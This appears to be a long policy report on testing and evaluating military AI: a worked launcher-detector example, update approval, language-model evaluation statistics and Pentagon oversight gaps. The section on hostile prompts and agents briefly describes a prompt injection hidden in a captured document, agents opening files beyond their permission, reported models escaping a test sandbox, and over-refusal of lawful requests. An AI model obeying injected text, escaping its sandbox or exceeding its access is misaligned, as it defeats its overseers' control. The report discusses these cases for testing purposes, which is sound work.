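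One way to estimate how many launchers the detector misses is to have people review a sample of the photographs it didn't flag. A random sample would contain very few missed launchers, so reviewers find more by sampling the photographs that scored just below the threshold. Suppose that, in the north, the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged photographs contain 150 of the 250 missed launchers. A sample of 1,000 from that group would contain about 30, from which the reviewers could estimate the 150. The detector found 750, so its recall can't be much above 750 out of 900, or 83 per cent. Even allowing for sampling error, this shows that recall has fallen from 90 per cent. But the method doesn't count launchers that the model scored very low, and it relies on the reviewers to recognise launchers correctly.

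Strike assessment, in which analysts study what an attack hit, can reveal which of the alarms that led to attacks were false. However, a burnt-out lorry may be hard to identify, and the unit that ordered the strike has a reason to call it a launcher. Strike assessment reveals almost nothing about launchers the detector missed. To find those, an army can use the enemy's own actions. If radar traces a rocket to a clearing that a drone had photographed an hour earlier, analysts can check whether the detector missed the launcher. Launchers that fire may not be typical of those that hide, but this sample doesn't depend on what the detector flagged.

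Both methods depend on recorded inputs. The unit has to keep the photograph, the model's score, the version number and the analyst's decision, because it may not learn what was in the photograph until months later, when troops capture the ground or a prisoner describes where the launchers were. Keeping only the photographs that triggered alarms would save storage, but the unit would have no record of the targets the model missed.

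The army can also create cases with a known answer. It could drive a captured launcher, or a good copy, through snow under its own drones and count how often the detector finds it. Mixing those photographs into the analysts' normal work would test the analysts too. A few dozen passes by one vehicle would give only a rough detection rate, but it would come from the theatre and season in which the detector is used.

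Finally, the army can run a new version beside the old one on the same photographs, without acting on the new version's alarms. Reviewers then need to check only the photographs on which the two disagree. If the versions differ on 3,000 of 100,000 photographs, and reviewers find 146 launchers that only the new version flagged and 20 that only the old one did, the new version has found 126 more. Reviewers can tell which version is better without knowing how many launchers there were, but they can't tell how good either one is, because they never see the launchers that both missed. The comparison also leaves out how analysts respond to the new version's alarms, and they may respond differently once they depend on those alarms.

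### Approving an update

If every retraining required full approval, a version retrained for snow might not reach the army until spring. The National Academies heard of a programme whose owner limited updates so tightly that the restrictions held back the AI in the equipment. But an update can change performance anywhere in the operating envelope, so leaving the decision to the developers is a poor alternative.

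Project Maven had no formal performance requirements for its models, so after testing, users and the Maven team decided together whether an update performed well enough in operational conditions compared with existing methods without AI. Users know what they need better than a distant office does, but they see far more of a detector's false alarms than of its misses, so they could easily welcome an update that raised fewer alarms because it detected less.

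The opposite approach is to freeze the model. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates military flying, recommends that early uses of machine learning in air systems rely on fixed models within a defined operating envelope. A fixed model is easier to approve because the version in service is the one that testers examined. Freezing the model doesn't stop drift, as the detector's first month in the north shows, so the approach works only if someone enforces the envelope.

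A change plan that officials agree in advance falls between the two. The developer and the approving official decide before fielding which changes they expect, what tests each must pass and who can release it. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts plans of this kind for medical software. For the detector, one might look like this:

| Change | Evidence needed | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
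| Retraining for terrain already approved | All subgroup limits, then a week running beside the old version | Programme manager |
| New camera | A new test set taken with that camera | Programme manager, if independent testers agree |
| New theatre | Scores weighted for local scenes, plus tests on local civilian vehicles | Official who accepted the original risk |
| Alarms go directly to a weapon | New operational test | Full approval from the beginning |

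A change is small enough to skip full re-approval if the plan provided for it, the tests can detect the harm it might do, and the system's use and operating envelope stay the same. The number of altered lines or weights is a poor guide to this, because retraining may change every weight and barely affect the model's errors, while moving the alarm threshold changes one number and can double the false alarms. For a similar reason, British policy treats a new processor or operating system as a possible "substantive" modification.

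Plans like this also spare senior officials from examining every update, which they couldn't do anyway. In February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Urgent changes need a separate review process. The National Academies advise leaders designing one for AI to consider existing models, such as the US Air Force's emergency reprogramming of electronic warfare equipment when a new threat appears. Retraining an AI system takes longer than loading a new threat file, because developers need data on the new threat and testers have to repeat the earlier tests. An emergency release could have a time limit, after which the unit must return to the old version unless the full tests are complete.

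The main danger of approving small changes is that their effects add up. Suppose each version is allowed to lose up to one percentage point of recall in snow compared with the version before it. Seven updates that each lose a full point would take the detector from 86 per cent to 79, below its minimum of 80. A test on 200 snow photographs has a margin of error of about 5 points, so no single loss would stand out, and the seventh update might pass by luck. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one that officials originally approved, as well as with its predecessor. The plan could also require a full review after a certain number of updates or a year, whichever comes first.

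Testers will also need new photographs. CDAO warns testers in its slides that they will almost certainly divide their data wrongly the first time and should save some for later. But if they spread 200 snow photographs over four updates, each test gets only 50, and the margin of error on a recall of 86 per cent grows to about 10 percentage points. An army that plans frequent updates has to keep collecting test data for as long as the system is in service.

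### Rolling back and withdrawing

Reverting to an earlier version is the quickest response to a bad update, if the unit still has the old version and it still runs. A new camera may produce images that the old model can't handle, or other software may depend on the new model. The old version can also be worse. If the new detector had a fault with buses, reverting in the north would cut false alarms on buses but lower expected recall from 88 to 75 per cent and bring back the false alarms on tankers. Testers should score the fallback version in the new theatre before anyone needs it.

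Under the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, if a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, including on ethical grounds, its users must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, they must halt it "in a safe manner". This rule depends on someone having defined the bounds. If nobody has set a limit on false alarms for tankers, for example, nobody has to act on a rate of 40 per cent.

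Withdrawing a weakened detector can also do harm. Suppose analysts have time to check 5,700 of every 100,000 photographs. If the detector selects the photographs, they see 750 of the 1,000 launchers. If they choose at random, they would see 57. When the detector only prompts analysts, a unit might reasonably keep using it while the developers repair it, with a warning about snow and a lower threshold for snowy scenes. If the same detector were mistaking ambulances for targets and sending those alarms to a gun, the army should disconnect it from the gun before investigating.

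## How are general-purpose language models tested?

The launcher detector does one job, and testers can mark each of its answers right or wrong. A general-purpose language model may do many jobs, such as drafting a supply plan or translating a captured letter, and American operational testers have no manual for it. The Department of Defense excluded reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" from Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, and promised to update the manual when test procedures for them matured.

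### A gap in the rules

The exclusion still applies. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of manuals, showed no change to Manual 5000.101, and no later revision appears to be public.

Instruction 5000.98 covers operational testing of all military equipment, so it applies to language models. But an office that subscribes to a chatbot may not think of it as equipment.

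Read literally, the exclusion depends on the kind of model, not the task. If the army replaced the launcher detector with a general-purpose model that accepts photographs, the manual's rules on data cards, independent test sets and monitoring would no longer apply, even though analysts would receive the same alarms and could pass them to the same artillery. Britain's JSP 936 avoids this problem because it also covers language models.

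The closest American substitute is guidance from CDAO. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima inside that office in August 2023 to develop, evaluate and monitor generative AI, according to CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes a toolkit for project leaders, released in December 2024, with 33 additional tools for the risks of generative AI and a prescreening guide that helps teams decide whether they need generative AI at all. The toolkit is a technical resource, and projects can ignore it without breaking any testing rule.

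On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the development of standard TEVV methods for national security AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, working through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit them. The deadline passed on 3 October, and no such methods appear to be public. They may still have been written, since White House officials review them first and the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate".

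### Why these models are hard to test

Suppose the army gives its intelligence staff an assistant built on a commercial language model. Analysts file several hundred reports a day, and officers ask the assistant questions such as where the enemy has moved launchers since Monday.

A good answer to that question could be worded in many ways. An answer can also list every location and still mislead, for example by turning an analyst's "possible launcher" into a definite one. Officers will also find uses for the assistant that nobody planned. Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that some Pentagon officials have staff draft reports to Congress with GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot service. A good score on questions about launchers is weak evidence of how well the assistant does any of these other jobs, and testers can't define an operating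 envelope for whatever an officer might type.

Error rates can differ widely between tasks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a 2025 test of how often models make things up. Leading models did so on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions, and on up to 94 per cent of questions about things that don't exist. Newer models may do much better, and it is a problem that published results go out of date so quickly.

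The assistant may also answer the same question differently each time, since language models usually choose each word partly at random. An accuracy of 90 per cent could mean that it always gets nine questions in ten right and the tenth wrong, or that it gets each question right nine times in ten. In the second case, if ten officers asked the same question, the chance that all ten received a correct answer would be only 35 per cent.

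Vendors rarely show buyers their training data, which may include much of the public internet. Testers therefore can't audit the data as they did for the launcher detector, and can't rule out that the model was trained on a published test. The vendor can also change the model without changing the product's name, so an army may be using a different model from the one it approved a few months earlier.

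Some assistants can also use tools, so a mistake can lead to an action. If the army lets its assistant send drones to check reported sightings, an invented sighting wastes a flight and may leave a real launcher unwatched.

### Building a test for one task

The army can start with questions from its own work, which might be 500 that officers asked during an exercise. It would keep the reports needed to answer them and have experts list the facts that each answer must contain. Some of the questions should have no answer in the reports, to check whether the assistant indicates this or makes one up. The army should also run the test on its own network, because it can't be sure that questions sent to a vendor's servers will stay secret.

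Testing has to cover the documents a model draws on as well as the model itself. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026), a set of official slides, warns that hallucination is more likely when a model relies only on public web data than when it can draw on the department's data. A vendor's score for the model alone may therefore overstate or understate how well the assistant that officers use performs.

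If the assistant answers 450 of the 500 questions correctly, its accuracy on those questions is 90 per cent. The margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points when testers use that figure to estimate its accuracy on similar questions in general. Variation between runs adds further uncertainty. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards agency NIST, propose a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is. NIST illustrated the method with 22 leading language models on three public benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Asking each question several times also reduces uncertainty, but ten answers to one question provide less evidence than answers to ten different questions.

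Experts then grade the answers, ideally without knowing which model or person wrote them. For a summary, they can check whether every launcher appears, whether the locations are right and whether doubtful sightings are still described as doubtful. Two experts should grade some of the same answers, as the two labellers did with the photographs of lorries. Testers often use a second language model as the grader because it can grade thousands of answers overnight. But it may give long or confident answers higher grades than they deserve, so experts still need to check a sample of its grades. The sample should include answers that it marked correct, so that experts can find errors it missed.

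### Hostile prompts, human baselines and agents

Red-teamers try to make the assistant fail. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model will read. For example, a captured document might contain an instruction to leave a certain village out of summaries. A single success shows that the attack is possible but, as with the launcher detector, the share of attempts that succeed doesn't measure how often the assistant will fail in the field. Testers can also check whether the assistant refuses lawful requests because they mention weapons.

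The army can check whether it gains anything from the assistant by giving the same questions to officers who use it and officers who don't. Suppose the officers alone score 85 per cent in 40 minutes, the assistant alone scores 90 per cent in one minute, and officers using it score 90 per cent in ten minutes. The assistant clearly helps, but the officers' nine extra minutes of checking don't raise the score, perhaps because of automation bias or because the remaining errors are hard for anyone to spot. NIST says its centre for AI testing has drafted a guide to measuring "uplift", the difference that AI makes to people's performance, and is taking comments until February 2027.

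Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, need different tests. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a 20-step task correctly only 82 per cent of the time. Testers also have to examine the steps the agent took, because it may reach the right result after opening files it had no permission to read. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, excludes agents and red-teaming from its scope but lists extra difficulties that agents raise, such as reliability, the design of the software around the model, and the configuration of the sandbox, a closed copy of the real computer systems.

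The sandbox can fail. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An army that tests an agent on a network connected to live systems already takes some of the risks of fielding it.

### Has the new version got worse?

When a vendor releases an update, testers can run a regression test to check whether the assistant's performance has worsened. A small test will probably not detect a fall in accuracy from 90 to 88 per cent, even though this would mean 2,000 more wrong answers a month if officers ask 100,000 questions.

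Testers first choose how often they are willing to be wrong. With the usual 5 per cent significance level, they will report a difference one time in 20 when there is none. With 80 per cent power, they will detect a real fall of this size four times in five. If each version answers a separate set of questions, the number needed for each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

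Here p₁ is 0.90 and p₂ is 0.88. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The result is about 3,800 questions for each version, or roughly 7,700 in all.

Giving both versions the same questions reduces this number, because one version no longer gets an easier set by luck. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better. What matters is d, the share of questions that only one of them answers correctly:

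n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Questions that only one version gets right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 19.6% (the versions' errors are unrelated) | 3,800 |
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 6% | 1,200 |
| 4% | 800 |

In the third row, 4 per cent of the answers change from right to wrong in the new version and 2 per cent change from wrong to right, so the score falls by two points. Even in the first row, the army has to write only half as many questions as before, because both versions answer the same 3,800.

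Testers don't know d in advance, but can estimate it from a trial with a few hundred questions. Random variation raises d, because the same version will get some questions right on one run and wrong on the next. Averaging several runs of each question reduces this effect.

The saving in experts' time is large. Grading the 2,400 answers to 1,200 shared questions takes 200 hours at five minutes per answer, or one week for five experts. Grading 7,700 answers would take them more than three weeks.

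A small change in the average score can also hide a large change on one kind of question. If a tenth of the questions involve map coordinates, a 20-point fall on those alone would lower the overall score by two points. The army would probably care more about that fall than about the average, so testers should score each kind of question separately, as they did with snow and tanker lorries.

### The demand for new models within 30 days

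Hegseth said in his January 2026 strategy that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". The Department of War requires CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be ready for deployment within 30 days of public release, and requires buyers to treat this as a primary criterion when choosing a model.

The strategy requires the ability to deploy within 30 days, but it does not oblige a unit to use a model that has failed a test. However, it also calls for eliminating "blockers" to several things, including "test and evaluation and certification". Hegseth more likely meant the testing requirements themselves than obstacles to testing, because the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

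Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deadline to Memorandum 11, but the public text contains none. It calls for the most advanced models to be broadly available "without delay". It also requires assurance that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines "robust" to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. This standard is demanding for a chatbot, and the memorandum doesn't explain how to measure it.

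The White House memorandum is more specific about updates. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system on which missions depend without the government's knowledge and approval. If the army wrote this into its contract for the assistant, it could keep the March version until testers had compared it with the June one. The clause would be most useful if the vendor also had to keep both versions running during the test. The memorandum also includes plans for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

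### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

The Pentagon gives ordinary staff access to these models through GenAI.mil, which it launched on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported in September that about three million people have access and more than two million used the service in a single week.

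Konkel and Kelley (2026) report in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July. It came almost two months later, after what Tucker (2026) describes in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* as months of security testing. All three products have cleared Impact Level 5, which allows them to handle sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance covers data protection and doesn't show how often a model leaves something out of a summary.

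Anthropic's Claude is missing from the service because of a contract dispute, not its accuracy. The company wanted terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. Vincent reports that the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that a federal judge ruled the designation illegal in August.

The Pentagon increased the number of approved vendors of advanced models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight on 1 May 2026. Kane and Chaudhry object that it didn't expand its capacity to evaluate the models to match. Errors on these networks can matter more than on GenAI.mil, since commanders have already used a language model to help choose targets in the campaign against Iran.

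If each of the eight vendors released a new model every three months, testers would have to compare 32 versions a year. At 200 hours per version, comparing them on a single task would take 6,400 hours, about a year's work for four experts. An army could staff that work for its most dangerous uses of AI but not for hundreds of office tasks.

### Who tests the models?

No accuracy results for the models on GenAI.mil appear to be public. The best-known published evaluation is still the 2024 exercise with medical chatbots. CDAO ran it with the non-profit Humane Intelligence, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. The exercise produced a count of problems but no error rate.

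CDAO had planned a test closer to the one described above. In February 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the company Scale AI had a one-year contract to provide CDAO with a testing framework and sets of military questions, for tasks such as organising the findings of after-action reports. It is unclear whether anyone used these to approve a model.

Kane and Chaudhry accuse the department of a "rent-a-bench" approach, in which it relies on vendors' benchmarks instead of owning its methods and test facilities. A buyer can use vendors' benchmarks to rule out weak models cheaply, but the vendor chooses which results to publish, its model may have trained on the questions, and the questions don't come from the army's work. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and the article doesn't document which benchmarks officials relied on for which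 model. The department may also have secret tests. Still, the charge fits the public record, where measurements of performance on military tasks are harder to find than security clearances.

NIST publishes its methods. Its testing centre was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre's web page, now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. In May 2026 the centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the NSA has a key role in the government's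 new voluntary programme for testing models.

These evaluations mostly test whether a model could help someone do harm, such as build a chemical weapon. A model that can't may still make mistakes in military work, such as losing track of which reports are about launchers, and an army needs to know about those too.

NIST's work on methods is more useful for that purpose. It has drafted practices for automated benchmarks, though its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In response to the draft, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that accuracy alone isn't enough to judge an agent's reliability. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that scores models on data withheld from developers, starting with models that handle images as well as text. Withholding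 the data solves the problem of leaked questions, but the army would still have to supply military questions.

### Is it better to field first or test first?

Supporters of fast adoption see delay as a danger in itself. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the premise of Hegseth's strategy as a race won by whichever side learns and fields fastest. During a delay, the old model also keeps making errors that a new one might avoid. If the assistant answers 100,000 questions a month, and its current version is right 90 per cent of the time and a new one 93 per cent, three months of testing leads to 9,000 extra wrong answers.

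Widespread use can reveal faults too rare for any practical test to find. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000. If two million people each have one conversation in a week, it will occur about 20 times, but someone has to notice it. An officer will probably spot a garbled place name but miss a launcher that the assistant left out of a summary, just as the analysts never saw the photographs that the detector failed to flag. The strategy's usage metrics won't reveal such omissions either, because people may happily use an assistant whose errors they can't see.

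The argument about old models also depends on the new one being better at the army's task, and the test is meant to establish whether it is. Newer models usually score higher overall, but an update can be worse at reading coordinates or more likely to guess.

The 30-day target seems workable for updating a model that the army already uses for a task it has tested. With 1,200 questions ready and five experts available, the comparison takes about a week, and the army could then release the new version to a few hundred officers before everyone else. For a new task, 30 days may not be enough even to write the questions and agree on the answers. Security approval may also take up some of that time. Kane and Chaudhry report that a single authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months. They would speed up this step by granting provisional approvals, while keeping a separate, independent test of what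 the model can do.

That seems a sensible division for office work, where staff can check a draft before they send it. For work on targets, the army should keep the old version, whose error rate officers know, until the new one has passed a test on the same questions, even if that takes longer than 30 days.

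## Are the rules followed, and who checks?

Most American testing rules are the Pentagon's own policies, and most of the people who check whether programmes follow them work for it. The main outside check is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which can question officials, read internal documents and publish its findings. It can't stop a programme, and the Pentagon can reject its recommendations.

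### What officials told the auditors

For its October 2026 report on responsible AI, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI system each. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Some of the systems identify targets, while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions.

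GAO checked each system against six "tenets" of responsible AI from a May 2021 memo. The tenets call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo is "not a department instruction". The Pentagon expects programmes to follow the tenets, but a programme that ignores them does not break a formal rule.

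EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your organisation set up a body to oversee AI, or begun to? | 9 yes |
| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | 7 yes |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will someone monitor the outputs continuously after fielding? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
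| Do any of the system's requirements match the tenets? | 4 no |

It is arguably more worrying that four officials reported no risks than that six reported some. Dstl advises in its guide that assessors who find no failures probably haven't looked hard enough. But some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain why the four reported no risks and why three officials didn't know about monitoring. For a system under Manual 5000.101, the test strategy should already contain a monitoring plan.

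A Marine Corps official reported that the responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, where many of the most dangerous systems run. An Air Force official reported that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models. Better contracts could help, but in a separate review GAO found that the Pentagon had no policy requiring officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which terms on testing and data rights had worked.

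The ten systems are under 3 per cent of the 378 uses the Pentagon had counted, and CDAO officials think the real total is higher. GAO warns that its results don't represent the whole department. Even in a random sample of ten, four "no" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The officials who answered GAO's questions were describing their own projects, and they did so between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy put more weight on speed.

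The survey covered governance more than testing, so an official could truthfully report having an oversight body and a monitoring plan for a detector that nobody had tried on an independent test set. There appears to be no public audit of how many programmes follow Manual 5000.101.

### A small office and a council that stopped meeting

CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to help programmes apply the guidance. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including an AI ethicist, but only three people were in post by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Kane and Chaudhry report that the division had begun writing clearer testing processes that spring, but then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office.

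The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four organisations told GAO that they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was designing its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others had done. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including the generative AI toolkit, for the gap. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter to set its duties or how often it meets, so it could lapse again.

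In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both, but NPR reported that it had done neither by 22 October.

### The cuts at DOT&E

DOT&E, the independent office that oversees operational testing, has lost about half of its civilian posts. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, and to reduce its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published that June, lists the authorised civilian posts before and after the order:

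| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Some accounts describe a fall from 126 posts to 30. The figure of 126 also comes from GAO's briefing and apparently uses a different starting point. Most of the posts restored since June 2025 went to space and cyber. Land warfare, which would presumably cover the driverless supply truck, has five posts instead of 19.

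DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but the remaining staff have more work. Posts outside the front office fell from 72 before the cuts to 38 in January 2026, so the number of programmes per post rose from about 3.7 to about 4.6.

DOT&E's action officers, who follow individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that troops were now more likely to get weapons with undocumented faults. The officers have an interest in a larger office, but the staffing figures support their claim about workload. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that they also named electronic warfare as a gap. The Defense Science Board considers adaptive electronic warfare equipment the hardest AI to test. The reorganisation also closed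 the directorate responsible for policy and emerging technologies.

Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support. For about two months, staff could not access the test data that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, managed for them.

GAO found that some programmes were removed from the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because DOT&E decided that it no longer needed to oversee them. Programmes finish, merge and end every year, yet the list stayed between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024. DOT&E's decisions therefore probably explain much of the drop, unless it also stopped adding new programmes.

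In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on the middle-tier pathway for rapid prototyping and fielding, although Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The other 95 or so still have to follow the Pentagon's testing policy, but DOT&E does not review them. Action officers worry that the services could choose this pathway to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider making oversight of such programmes one of DOT&E's legal duties.

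Despite the staff cuts, the law still requires DOT&E to approve the operational test plans of every major defence programme, and to monitor and review live-fire testing. If its annual report is classified, it must also give Congress an unclassified version. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the armed services committees argued that the Pentagon was failing to meet this requirement. They also complained that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. DOT&E had also missed a deadline for a report to Congress on how the reorganisation had affected testing.

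GAO's June report describes a risk and doesn't identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts, but with fewer independent testers, faults are more likely to go undetected. The report covers all weapons, so it doesn't show how much the cuts have harmed AI testing in particular.

### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy created a Barrier Removal Board under the official in charge of research and engineering. The board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. It can refer other obstacles to the Deputy Secretary. Kane and Chaudhry report that its power covers testing as well as contracting and hiring.

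The effect of this power depends on where each testing rule comes from:

| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial operational test of a major programme before full production | Statute | No |
| DOT&E's approval of that programme's operational test plan | Statute | No |
| Operational test of a smaller AI purchase | Instruction 5000.98 | Apparently yes |
| Model cards, independent test set and monitoring plan | Manual 5000.101 | Apparently yes |

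Legal protection therefore depends more on the size of the programme than on the danger of the AI. If the army bought the launcher detector as a small piece of software, the laws on major programmes wouldn't apply, and almost all of its testing requirements would come from policies that the board could set aside. The driverless truck would have more protection if it were expensive enough to count as a major programme, but the board could apparently still waive the AI manual's extra requirements.

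The board may use this power carefully, for example by waiving a second security review of unchanged software but keeping the test of the model. No list of its waivers appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it does. A published list giving the rule waived, the reason and the person who accepted the risk would make its decisions easier to judge.

### The bodies that Congress ordered

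Congress ordered new bodies to build up the Pentagon's capacity for testing AI. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes three:

- A cross-functional team is to write the department-wide framework for assessing AI models, which must also cover testing procedures, security and compliance with the ethical principles.
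- A task force is to create AI sandboxes in which staff can train and try out models, and set common requirements for them.
- An AI Futures Steering Committee is to shape long-term AI strategy. This seems to be the body that Kane and Chaudhry call a governance subcommittee, with the job of making clear who is accountable for AI oversight.

The sandbox task force was due by April 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025). The assessment team was due by June 2026 and its framework by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. On 18 August, Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon had established none of the three bodies. The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly announced establishing any of them since.

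The assessment team is the most important of them for testing, because it could give programmes common standards. But the act puts CDAO in charge of the team, and CDAO has struggled to staff its existing responsible AI work. A team formed six months late would also have only half the planned year to write the framework.

The next defence act could add duties, such as the incident reporting proposed in the House Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December 2026, the date of its text, so the proposals don't yet bind the Pentagon.

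### The case for fewer reviews

Supporters of streamlining argue that the Pentagon has too many reviewers doing similar work. Each service already has its own test agency. When he ordered the cuts, Hegseth said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" at DOT&E that hindered fielding the best systems, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes a similar complaint from officials about the department's technology offices, that their responsibilities overlap and their authority is unclear.

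Good evidence shows that cybersecurity approvals duplicate work. Offices are supposed to accept each other's reviews, but Kane and Chaudhry report that offices often still repeat the whole review. In a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, none reported getting an authority to operate in under six months. Kane and Chaudhry want more independent testing, but they also say that removing barriers that the law doesn't require is long overdue.

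Another complaint is that formal testing finds faults too late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) supports much of this. The average expected time for the Pentagon's major programmes to deliver a first usable capability rose from 10 years in 2019 to about 12 in 2025. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers had traditionally withheld findings from programmes until the final report was signed. Engineers could therefore spend weeks building on a design that testers already knew was faulty.

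Delay also creates risks in war. Hegseth has said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He means that the Pentagon should accept more uncertainty when it buys equipment so that troops don't have to fight without it. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he describes barriers such as testing and contracting as "operational risks" themselves.

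The launcher detector shows how much harm a delay can do. In the northern theatre, analysts short of time would see 750 launchers in every 100,000 photographs with the detector and about 57 without it. If the army took 100,000 photographs a month, a six-month wait for a test report would leave more than 4,000 photographs of launchers unseen, and some of those launchers would fire on its troops.

### The case for independent testers

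Defenders of DOT&E reply that testers aren't always to blame when a fault is discovered late. GAO compares testing to a canary in a coal mine. Programmes often start with optimistic assumptions about cost, schedule and performance, and testing shows that those assumptions were wrong. With less testing, a programme may finish on time, but troops will receive equipment that still has the fault.

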